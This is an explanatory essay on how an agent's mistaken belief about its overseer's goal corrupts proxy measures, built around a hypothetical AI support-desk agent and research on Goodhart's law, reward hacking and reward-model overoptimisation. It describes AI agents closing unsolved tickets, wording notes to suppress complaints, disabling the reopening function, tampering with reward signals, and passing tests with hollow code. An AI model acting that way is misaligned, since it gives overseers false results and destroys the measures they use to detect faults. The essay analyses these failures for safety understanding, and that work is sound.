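# How an agent's mistaken belief about its overseer's goal corrupts proxy measures

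## What goes wrong when an agent misreads what its overseer wants?

People often delegate work whose results they cannot see directly. A school wants its pupils to learn and looks at exam scores. A company that trains a coding assistant wants correct programs and checks whether the programs pass their tests. The school and the company are both overseers, meaning people or bodies whose goals someone else is supposed to serve. An overseer mostly cannot observe its true goal, G, so it relies on a proxy, M, a measure that is easier to read and normally goes with G. The agent doing the work, human or machine, has to infer the overseer's goal from instructions, examples and reactions. This inferred goal may match neither G nor M.

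Even an agent that means to help will do the wrong work if it infers the wrong goal. By acting on its mistake, it may also break whatever made M a sign of G. The overseer then gets a worse result and has a less reliable measure for noticing it.

Economists ran into a related problem in the 1970s. To control inflation, central banks adopted targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to an account in the voice of the British economist Charles Goodhart, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the aggregates that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".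 *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the same words as the original formulation, and the conference paper was reprinted as Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The version most people know, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

The reposted account describes the sentence as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. The line therefore offers little support for a theory, and it leaves the mechanism behind the pattern unexplained. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) clarifies that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The usual explanation for their collapse is that people who know about a target have an incentive to hit it by any means available, but a misunderstanding can do the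 same damage without that incentive.

### A support desk

In a hypothetical example, a software company's support desk wants customers' problems solved (G). It can't see whether they are, because customers seldom write in to say their program works again. Instead, it tracks the share of tickets that staff close and customers do not reopen within two weeks (M).

A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others, shows why M works. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses one to analyse proxies, with a node for each attribute of a task. At the desk, an arrow runs from "staff work on the problem" to "problem solved", and another from there to "ticket closed". A third arrow runs from "problem solved" to "customer reopens the ticket", so mistakes lower M because customers who are still stuck complain.

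Now the desk brings in an AI agent to handle tickets, and things go wrong in four steps.

1. *Evidence about the goal.* The agent sees a manager ask the team to get the queue down before the weekend. It sees praise on days when the queue is short, and a dashboard with the number of open tickets at the top. Nobody writes "solve the customers' problems", since everybody takes that for granted.
2. *A wrong inference.* The agent concludes that the desk wants few open tickets. The evidence fits this reading about as well as it fits the truth, because until now the staff shortened the queue by solving things.
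3. *An action.* The agent answers the quick questions and closes everything else with a polite note. This is an intervention: the agent sets "ticket closed" directly, whatever has or hasn't happened to the problem. (A manager who merely picked out last year's best-scoring team would be selecting on M, and would leave the causes of M as they were.)
4. *A changed relation between M and G.* A closed ticket used to be a consequence of a solved problem. Now it is a consequence of the agent's wish for a short queue.

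A made-up example shows how much the fourth step can hide. Suppose 100 tickets arrive each week. Before the agent arrived, staff solved and closed 80. They closed another 10 that they wrongly believed they had solved, and customers reopened 8 of those. They left the remaining 10 open. That puts M at 82%. The agent solves the 30 quick ones and closes the other 70 unsolved, so M now depends on how many of those 70 customers reopen their tickets.

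| Situation | Problems solved | M | Chance that a ticket counted in M was solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent | 80 of 100 | 82% | 98% |
| Agent; 80% of unsolved tickets reopened | 30 of 100 | 44% | 68% |
| Agent; 40% reopened | 30 of 100 | 72% | 42% |
| Agent; 10% reopened | 30 of 100 | 93% | 32% |

If customers keep reopening tickets at the old rate, M drops by almost half and somebody investigates. But there's little reason to expect that rate to hold, because reopening a ticket now brings a second instant closure instead of a person. Customers learn to give up, phone, or file a new ticket, which M counts separately. At a 40% reopening rate, M dips by ten points while the number of solved problems falls by fifty. At 10%, M is the highest it has ever been, but a ticket's inclusion in M is almost no evidence that it was solved. The chance is 32%, compared with 30% for a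 ticket drawn at random.

This is proxy corruption, a change caused by an agent's action after which M no longer carries the information about G that it carried before. It comes in degrees, and the desk's historical data do not show it in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI failure modes, argues that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference distribution is only limited evidence and does not establish that the policy which maximises the proxy also maximises the target. Designers therefore have to validate a proxy under the interventions it will guide. The analysis also warns against the exaggeration that every proxy turns harmful under pressure. The desk's proxy worked well while people closed tickets because they had solved them.

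### Ways for the damage to happen

The support-desk agent was trying to shorten the queue, which is neither the goal nor the proxy, and it broke M as a side effect. Manheim's (2018) *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar problem, causal model failure, in which an agent acts on a model that misrepresents what causes what, and its interventions break the causal structure that the model relied on. Manheim's agent is wrong about the world, whereas the desk agent is wrong about its overseer, but the two errors can easily occur together. An agent that doesn't know its overseer wants problems solved has little reason to check how closing tickets affects the evidence that they were solved.

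Manheim also describes what he calls accidental steering, where several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. His definition of failure does not require any of them to be malicious. For example, a second agent at the desk might redirect all customer replies to a help forum. This change would be harmless alone, but combined with the first agent's closures it would prevent any reopening. Damage from such side effects is probably the hardest for an overseer to catch, since a search for agents that optimize for the metric would find nothing.

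An agent may instead take M to be the goal. Suppose it studies the dashboard and decides that the desk exists to produce a high share of tickets that are closed and never reopened. It might then word its closing notes to discourage replies. Accounting researchers call the human version surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) describes managers who lose sight of what a measure stands for and treat the measure as the thing itself. Managers who had taken part in choosing the firm's strategy did this less. Unexpectedly, the researchers found no such effect from taking part in deliberation about the strategy.

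Real confusion seems to explain at least part of surrogation better than deliberate gaming does. Earlier research had shown that tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but the study *Surrogation* found that the mere presence of a measure is enough to produce it, without pay attached. A manager who gains nothing from a good score has no obvious motive to fake one. The study also supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and its meaning apart.

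*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a software counterpart, in which a language model writes unit tests, small automatic checks on pieces of a program, as a sign that its code is correct. The tests pass, but without the careful development that normally lies behind passing tests; tests are "a symptom of good code, not a cause of it". In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) could not think of a good AI example of a proxy failing in this causal way, because most AI systems of the time did not act in environments where the problem could arise. Coding agents do act in such environments. The example doesn't settle whether the model misunderstood the request or understood it well enough and took a shortcut.

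Finally, the agent may alter the measuring process because it thinks the overseer wants that. If a manager grumbles that reopened tickets make the team look bad, the agent may infer that the manager wants them out of the figures and switch off the reopening function. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues for a much more general version of this problem. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever something about the world pleases them, and the agent has to work out what that something is. It may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this, because the reward was sent on every occasion from which the agent could learn. The paper calls this a fundamental ambiguity in the data about the goal. An agent that resolves it wrongly has reason to take control of sending the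 reward, after which the reward no longer tracks whatever it was supposed to indicate.

### Literal, gaming and mistaken agents

An overseer who finds 70 unsolved tickets marked as closed may be dealing with any of three quite different agents.

A literal optimiser's objective is M itself. It closes whatever raises the share, and it cannot misunderstand the manager because it has no belief about what the manager wants.

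A gaming agent knows that the measure M no longer tracks the overseer's goal G, and it exploits the gap for an objective of its own. For example, a contractor who is paid a bonus for closed tickets might close them to earn the bonus, knowing that the customers are still stuck.

A mistaken agent tries to serve its overseer but pursues a goal it has inferred wrongly. The queue-shortening agent is an example, because it would go back to the 70 tickets if it learned what its overseer wanted.

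Much of the early AI literature is about agents that optimise their stated objective literally. Manheim cites a list by the researcher Victoria Krakovna of systems that satisfied the stated objective but missed its point, including a program that returned an empty list as "sorted" and one that deleted the file containing the target output. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same problem: agents optimise the reward function that people give them, and people are bad at writing down what they want. It proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and infer the true objective from it. The paper's experiments suggest that this reduces harmful side effects. But the agent now acts on a belief about the designer's goal, which a literal optimiser doesn't have, and that belief can be wrong.

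The usual example of an agent gaming a measure is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant retell while cautioning that it may not be true. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the reward, even though they understood what the authorities wanted.

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) describes an assistant who buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano considers this assistant aligned because it is trying to do what the employer wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. He distinguishes ignorance of the world (the assistant doesn't see that an action has a side effect) from ignorance of the employer's preferences (it sees the side effect but doesn't realize it is bad). The assistant should ask when the matter is important and its confidence is low,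 but it can also misjudge when to ask. The support-desk agent is aligned in Christiano's sense, but the desk still has 70 angry customers and a useless dashboard.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. A system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and makes a mistake if it did not know its outputs would lead to such harm. The paper predicts that severe harm from mistakes will be significantly less likely, partly because there is no adversary and ordinary safety engineering applies. That is plausible for a single bad output, and the paper's definition of a mistake covers only short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm. The prediction is less reassuring for errors that spread over weeks and degrade the measurements in the meantime,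 because engineers need those measurements to find the fault.

These three kinds of agent need different remedies. Explaining the goal more clearly corrects a mistaken agent, but it has no effect on a literal optimiser unless someone also rewrites M, and a gaming agent already knows the goal. Behaviour alone often doesn't show which kind an agent is, so recent tests of AI agents such as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) and *BAITBENCH* (2026) also examine the agents' written reasoning or explanations.

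### A failure with no settled name

Researchers have separately studied the parts of the sequence that leads from misread evidence to a corrupted proxy, but they have no agreed term or standard model for the whole.

Manheim and Garrabrant define Goodhart effects as cases where optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The most relevant of their four kinds is the causal one, in which a regulator acts on a measure of its own goal, so misreading someone else's goal doesn't arise. More recent writing largely keeps to that frame. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the field's shared finding as a gap between proxy and goal that widens with pressure and belongs to "the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". That is a fair account of the statistics, but it omits the belief that led the agent to act.

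Work on reward inference, which estimates what someone wants from their choices, instructions, ratings or corrections, has the opposite gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask how an agent can recover the true objective from a flawed reward function and plan cautiously where it is unsure, but not how the agent's actions affect the measures people use to supervise it.

The remaining strand is about influence on feedback. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when an agent that learns from reward has an instrumental goal to tamper with the process that produces the reward, meaning that tampering helps it achieve whatever it is pursuing. An agent can have this goal without any false belief about what people want. Cohen and colleagues come closest to connecting mistaken beliefs with tampering, because they argue that a wrong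 hypothesis about what pleased people leads directly to interference with the signal. But their agent targets the signal itself, whereas the agent at the support desk never considered whether the dashboard was accurate.

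## How does acting on a proxy differ from selecting on it?

A person who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that good players tend to be tall. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses this example to illustrate the causal kind of proxy failure, and gives a test for telling it from the other kinds. The failure is causal if it goes away when we sample a world in which the proxy happens to be high, instead of doing something to make it high. Someone who picks a good player at random will probably get a tall one, whereas someone who practises until they are good will be the same height as before. Skill is evidence of height because height is one of its causes, but practice raises skill without affecting height, so skill gained through practice is not evidence of height.

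In causal inference, E[G | M = m] is the average value of the goal G among cases where the proxy M turned out to be m, and E[G | do(M = m)] is the average value of G when somebody sets M to m. A selector only needs E[G | M = m], which can be estimated from past records. An agent that forces M up gets E[G | do(M = m)], which those records generally don't determine.

The sample has to come from before anyone intervened. A manager at the support desk could safely pick a high-scoring week from the records made before the agent arrived, but not from later ones.

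A proxy that passes the test can still fail under selection. Height is a decent proxy for basketball ability, but a team that picked the tallest person on record would get Robert Wadlow, who stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. The proxy fails here even though nobody intervened on Wadlow's height, because he was far outside the range in which height and ability go together.

### Three places to intervene

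Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal graphs in which a regulator, their word for the overseer, spoils a proxy by intervening.

In the *shared cause* graph, some variable X affects both the goal G and the metric M, and the regulator sets X. X still affects both, so G may well improve. But G and M moved together because X varied, and the intervention removes whatever made it vary. Only the noise in each remains. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a pair of tests with correlated scores. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, which contribute to good results on both tests, the correlation will probably drop. Pupils may be no worse off, but one score would then be a less reliable predictor of the other.

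The *intermediary* graph is a chain in which the goal G affects X and X affects the metric M. Setting X directly cuts the arrow from G to X, which makes G and M independent. The regulator can then raise M as much as it likes without changing G. The support-desk agent intervened on X in this sense, since closing a ticket was the step between solving a problem and the desk's score.

*Metric manipulation* means setting M directly, which cuts every causal arrow into it, as when a teacher changes the grades. If the teacher changes only some grades, the grades become less useful but not useless.

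Acting on a proxy can corrupt it even when the agent has no false belief. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the regulator builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind and the model no longer holds there, no matter how well the regulator understood it beforehand.

A false belief about causes isn't sufficient for a causal failure. Suppose the regulator thinks that G causes M when X causes both, and only selects on M. The selection may bring in more noise than expected or reach an unfamiliar range of values, but it breaks no causal link. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model trained without regard to the causal structure behind its data can still end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. Ignorance of causes can therefore do damage under selection too,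 even though no causal link is broken.

### An illustration with numbers

In an invented example, a large group of pupils takes an exam. Each pupil's score is M = G + E, where G is how much the pupil understands and E is luck on the day. G and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between M and G is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A pupil who scores 2 has an expected G of 1, because half of the variance in scores comes from understanding.

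A school that admits the highest scorers doesn't change how scores relate to understanding, G. Its new pupils understand less than their scores suggest, but a pupil who scores 2 still has an expected G of 1.

Now suppose a tutor thinks the school wants pupils to impress examiners, and drills them in tricks for doing so. The tricks add an amount Y to each score, which is unrelated to understanding and varies between pupils with mean 0 and variance 9. The variance of M rises from 2 to 11. The correlation between G and M falls to 1/√11, about 0.30, and the expected G at a score of 2 falls to 2/11, about 0.18.

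Drilling also takes time away from learning. Suppose each unit of Y reduces G by half a unit, and understanding still counts toward the exam score as before. Each unit of Y then raises the score by a net half unit, and the correlation between M and G becomes about −0.34, so high scorers now understand less on average than low scorers.

A lenient examiner who adds 3 marks to everyone's score does a different kind of damage. The correlation stays at 0.71 and the ranking doesn't change, so a school that takes the top 1% gets the same pupils. A school with a fixed pass mark of 2 used to admit 8% of pupils and now admits 76%, and the average G of those admitted falls from 1.32 to 0.29.

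| Situation | Correlation of M and G | Expected G at M = 2 | Average G in the top 1% by M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M = G + E | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| Tutor adds Y | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Y also costs half a unit of G | −0.34 | −0.59 | −1.62 |
| Examiner adds 3 to every score | 0.71 | −0.50 | 1.88 |

The correlation alone can mislead an overseer about what happened. Suppose the school in the top row looks only at the 1% of pupils it admitted. Among them, the correlation between score and understanding is also about 0.30, the same as after the tutor's drilling, but only because the admitted pupils all have similar scores. The exam hasn't changed, and a score of 2 still implies the same understanding as before. To tell the two cases apart, the overseer has to compare what a given score implied about G before and after the selection or drilling, which requires occasionally observing G directly.

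### How bad can selection get?

In the example, harder selection always brings in better pupils as long as nobody tampers with the scores, but this result depends on the distribution of the error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) start from the same equation, in which a measure M equals the goal G plus an independent error. They select the fraction of cases with the highest M, then calculate the average G and the correlation between M and G among those cases as the fraction shrinks. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if further selection becomes useless for the goal, and a strong one if it becomes harmful.

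In the mildest case, where the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly, and G keeps rising.

Next they take a goal G spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error. Beyond a certain threshold, the correlation between the score and G is exactly zero, and selecting harder no longer changes the average G. The exponential distribution has no memory, so however large an error a case needed to clear the threshold, its expected excess beyond the threshold is the same. A higher score among the cases that clear it therefore carries no information about G.

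A power-law error, whose extreme values are far more common, is worse. As selection gets stronger, the average G first rises and then drops sharply. A case with a low G needs a bigger error to clear the bar, and with a power law, the bigger the error a case needs, the further it tends to overshoot. If the density of the error falls off as x to the power −β, a case with goal g that clears a high bar m has an expected score of m + (m − g)/(β − 2). This is larger when g is smaller, so among the cases that clear the bar, the worse ones score higher on average. Strong selection is harmful only relative to moderate selection, because in the limit the average G returns to what it would have been with no selection.

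When the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is thicker. If the goal's tail is thicker, the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter, and the correlation among the top cases approaches 1. If the error's tail is thick enough by comparison, the correlation turns negative, though perhaps only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plotted examples, this happens only at around the top one in four million cases.

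They also offer a rule of thumb that with thick-tailed errors it can be counterproductive to keep a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the original correlation. This is strict. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping no less than the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't apply to the exam, because the exam's errors are normal. If it did, the exam's ρ of 0.71 would rule out any selection, even though the top 1% there have an average G of 1.88. In practice, an overseer rarely knows the shape of the tail, and a sample of ordinary size contains few of the extreme errors that would reveal it.

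All of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error depends on the goal and has its thickest tail where G is worst. In this case, selecting on M drives the expected goal down without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of G.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this dependence between goal and error. For normal variables, they let a be the variance of G, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When a is larger than b, the average G among cases with M above a high threshold m grows in proportion to m, with coefficient (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The correlation between M and G among these cases still goes to zero as m rises, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call the outcome benign because G keeps improving.

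The requirement that a exceed b matters a great deal once someone has intervened. After the tutor's drilling, which lowers G, G has variance 3.25, the error E + Y has variance 10, and their covariance is −4.5. The coefficient is now −0.29, so selecting harder on exam scores steadily lowers expected G, even though all the variables are still normal and have no heavy tails. The theorems about selection take the joint distribution of goal and error as given, and the tutor has changed it.

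Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyze an example in which the goal G is exponentially distributed and the heavy-tailed error tends to be large where G is small. Selection drives G to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. So when the error depends on the goal, tail thickness alone is a poor guide to how selection affects the goal. The paper leaves open what happens when a heavy-tailed goal and its error depend on each other.

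### Optimising against a reward model

Researchers can measure some of this with language models. Developers commonly collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict them. They then optimise a language model's answers for the reward model's score. The reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer, so the optimised answers may score highly because of its errors.

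Checking this against real people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores.

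With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell. Gao and his co-authors plotted the score against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the gain was close to d(α − βd), where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. This gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gain from reinforcement learning fit a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d).

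If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, by a fixed fraction of the proxy's increase, like the one-half in the exam example. Gao and his co-authors therefore attribute the decline in the gold score mostly to answers outside the range where the proxy had been reliable. For instance, a proxy might have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true at some length.

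Their account of causal failure is less convincing. Suppose long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long. They say that selecting for length would produce longer answers without improving quality, and that this would look much like noise. By Garrabrant's test, though, picking a long answer from those the model already writes should give a more informative one on average. The failure should begin only when training teaches the model to pad its answers, which reinforcement learning can do but best-of-n can't.

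These experiments, which used language models from the GPT-3 family, are now mainly of historical interest for understanding agents that act. Gao and colleagues did not expect their work to capture adversarial effects, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy, because the models weren't powerful enough. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could do this. The main limitation they stated was that the gold model defined the goal, so the experiments left out any gap between the labels and what people intend.

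Later work has mostly refined the picture of selection. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports a proof that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. Its model also implies that even a crude proxy can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

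Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or of the divergence budget if that is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%, so returns to more data diminish steeply. Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, strongly support these diminishing returns. They are less decisive about the square root, because a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

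The authors conclude that reward optimisation resembles choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal any separate effect of acting on a proxy, because both of their optimisation methods pick or reweight answers that a reference model has already written. They leave policy training to future work.

### The dog and the barometer

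In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant supposed that AI systems that acted in the right sort of environment would easily avoid causal errors. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) built a small environment to test whether standard learning algorithms avoid these errors.

A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. It gets 8 points for going out without a coat in the sun and 4 for wearing a coat in the rain, and loses 8 for wearing a coat in the sun or going without one in the rain. Air pressure determines the coming weather with 90% reliability, but the dog can't see the pressure. It can see the current weather and a barometer, which is right 90% of the time. It can also wait, or press a button that makes the barometer read high at the next step. It loses 1 point for doing either, and the button doesn't affect the pressure or the weather.

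In the main experiment, each period's pressure is independent of the last, so the best plan is to wait until the barometer reads high and then leave without a coat. When the high reading is genuine, the chance of sun is 82% and going out without a coat earns an expected 5.1 points. If the reading follows a button press, the chance of sun is 50% and the same choice has an expected score of zero.

Ashton trained two algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. DQN learns "off-policy", meaning that it estimates the value of the best policy from stored experience, which it may have gathered under a different policy. A2C learns "on-policy", from the results of its current policy. With the pressure hidden, A2C found the waiting plan in all ten runs and averaged 4.15 points. In all ten of its runs, DQN learned to press the button when the barometer read low and to go out without a coat when it read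 high, and it averaged 2.05. By the same arithmetic, a dog that never touched the button and dressed according to the barometer would average about 3.5, so DQN did worse by interfering with the barometer than it would have by trusting it.

When Ashton let the algorithms see the pressure, DQN found the best plan every time. DQN could evidently learn the task, but it went wrong when it had to rely on a proxy that it could also alter. In another experiment, where the pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, DQN again learned to press the button in all ten runs with hidden pressure. A2C did not learn to press it in any of them.

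Ashton hypothesizes that DQN makes the error because its store of experience doesn't record what the dog did just before each reading. Good outcomes after genuine high readings get mixed up with poor outcomes after pressed ones, so DQN overestimates the value of pressing the button, which has no effect on the weather. An on-policy learner trains on the results of its current behavior, so if it keeps pressing the button, those results include a run of wet walks. Ashton didn't test this explanation separately. The experiment used two algorithms at default settings in one toy problem, so it doesn't establish that off-policy learning is generally prone to the error. But it does show that Garrabrant was too optimistic about how easily learning systems avoid it.

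The dog is wrong about what a barometer reading means after a button press. It has no overseer whose goal it could misunderstand, and its own reward is the true goal.

### Selecting among agents that act

Garrabrant says causal failure can't arise when, for example, we choose between algorithms by how well they do on some test inputs, because the choice doesn't affect how well any of them performs. This seems right for a program that labels photographs.

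It is less clearly right for algorithms that change their surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift what a user likes. The designers' test models the user's underlying taste correctly but underestimates how easily it shifts. In the test, that taste carries as much weight as 50 past recommendations, but in reality it carries only as much as 5. Across the 100,000 versions of the algorithm that the simulation draws, the test score and the true satisfaction score have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best test score gets 61,099 on the test but 986 in reality, where the best available version would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about practice. Still, the designers in the simulation only selected, and the harm arose because the algorithms they selected among act on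 users.

Reinforcement learning has the same structure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction to climb. Optimising the proxy moves the policy through this solid until it meets a face and has to turn, after which the true reward may fall. In the paper's experiments on small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Mathematically, the optimiser is picking a point from a fixed set, but each point is a way of acting on the world, and some of those ways may include pressing the button.

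The exam figures can also illustrate this if each case is a candidate policy instead of a pupil and Y is how much the policy inflates its own score. Someone who selects the top 1% by M, without changing any scores, gets policies with an average Y of 7.2 and an average G of 0.8.

Whether a failure counts as causal depends on whose action we examine. Imagine a trainer who keeps whichever dogs most often leave the house with the barometer reading high. By Garrabrant's test, the trainer's failure is not causal, because the trainer only samples high scorers, and these turn out to be dogs that press the button. But the failure of a single dog that presses the button is causal, because a high reading that the dog merely waited for would still mean sun.

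## Where does a mistaken belief fit among the known kinds of proxy failure?

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* sorts proxy failures into four kinds, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave simple formal models of them.

- *Regressional.* Cases with a high M tend to have lucky errors as well as a high G, so G comes out lower than M suggests. This is what happened with the exam's top scorers.
- *Extremal.* Very high values of M occur in conditions where nobody has checked the proxy. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind is stronger than the gauge was built for.
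- *Causal.* The regulator (the overseer) does something that breaks the relation between M and G.
- *Adversarial.* An agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks that relation. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring NBA player who lies about his height.

The support-desk agent falls between the causal and adversarial kinds of proxy failure. It broke the proxy by closing unsolved tickets, which is one of the three ways Manheim and Garrabrant describe for a regulator to cause a causal failure. But here the agent acted instead of the regulator. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant add that their example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades would be a different case if the teacher were an agent instead of the regulator. They discuss agents under the adversarial heading, where the agent's aims conflict with the regulator's, but the support-desk agent has no conflicting aim that it knows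 of.

The kinds are also hard to tell apart in practice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* applies the taxonomy to coding agents and classifies 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations as extremal failures, because the agents satisfied the automatic check to a pathological degree. By Garrabrant's test, these failures look at least partly causal. A program that passed the same check after ordinary development would probably work, so the problem seems to come from how the agents passed it.

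### Campbell's law and cobras

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failure by whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive. Without an incentive, the agent can still exploit a choice that it expects the regulator to make. They connect this case to Campbell's law. Under that law, the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor.

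In this model, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is its goal and X is noise. The agent sees this metric and picks its own, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's goal. Suppose G_R, G_A and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Over all states, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A, so it looks useless to the agent. But the regulator keeps states with a high M_R, where X is usually positive. Selecting the top 10% of states by M_R raises the correlation between M_A and G_A to about 0.85.

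The trick depends on the agent knowing what the regulator measures. The support-desk agent would close the same tickets if the desk measured nothing.

When the regulator does offer an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant speak of a cobra effect, after the bounty on dead cobras. The incentive adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent already wanted, so the agent's new goal is G_A + M_R. The agent then looks for some cause of the metric, Y, that the regulator never observed or that had always been constant, and changes it. In the cobra story, Y is snake breeding. (There is also a non-causal version, in which the agent only selects. A school paid by exam results could turn away weak applicants.)

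The support desk also has a Y, which is the reason for closing a ticket. People had always closed tickets after trying to solve the problem, so nobody thought of this reason as something that could vary, but the agent varied it. However, the agent's goal doesn't include M_R. The agent pursues Ĝ, its estimate of G_R, and any change in the metric is a side effect. M could therefore fall to 44% in the earlier example if customers kept reopening tickets at the old rate, whereas a contractor paid a bonus on M would have changed tactics long before it fell that far.

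Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the cobra effect to "incompletely aligned goals". One could stretch this phrase to cover the support-desk agent, since a short queue isn't the desk's goal, but it would then also cover Christiano's assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The phrase doesn't distinguish between an agent that wants something different from its overseer and one that is wrong about what its overseer wants. Explaining the cobra effect doesn't require that distinction, because the breeders understood the bounty.

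### Failures among several agents

Manheim later described five ways agents can spoil each other's optimisation. He calls it a failure when an agent that could have done well does worse, by its own standards, because of what others did. By this definition, the manager is the agent that fails in the support desk example.

Three of the five modes involve an opponent who exploits a victim. In *adversarial optimisation*, the opponent steers towards cases the victim's model handles badly. In *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. In *goal co-option*, the opponent tampers with the system the victim runs on, for instance by altering its reward function.

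One of these, filtering, closely resembles what an agent can do while meaning to help. In one of Manheim's examples, an attacker manipulates a rating system by discouraging reviews from the customers who are likely to be least satisfied. The support agent that worded its closing notes to discourage replies was nobody's opponent, but it distorted the desk's score in the same way and deprived the manager of the same evidence.

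*Accidental steering* occurs when agents' combined changes to a system have an effect that at least one of them didn't expect. It can happen without an opponent. In Manheim's first toy model, a metric tracks the goal up to some level a, but raising it further harms the goal. Each agent raises the metric by less than a, but together they raise it by more. If a is 10, three agents who each add 4 do harm that none of them would do alone. Even very simple agents can interact badly, as when two price-setting bots on Amazon raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

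Manheim's earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* (2018), has a definition that fits the support desk better. In that definition, a single agent alters the system in ways another agent didn't anticipate, which makes the other agent's optimisation fail. The manager didn't anticipate that the AI agent would change what a closed ticket meant, so the manager's measure stopped working.

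So accidental steering covers what happened to the manager, but not why the agent did it. The second agent in the earlier example, which sent customers' replies to a help forum, might have understood the desk's goal perfectly. The toy models are also about thresholds, but the support desk doesn't need one, because the first false closure already makes M slightly less informative.

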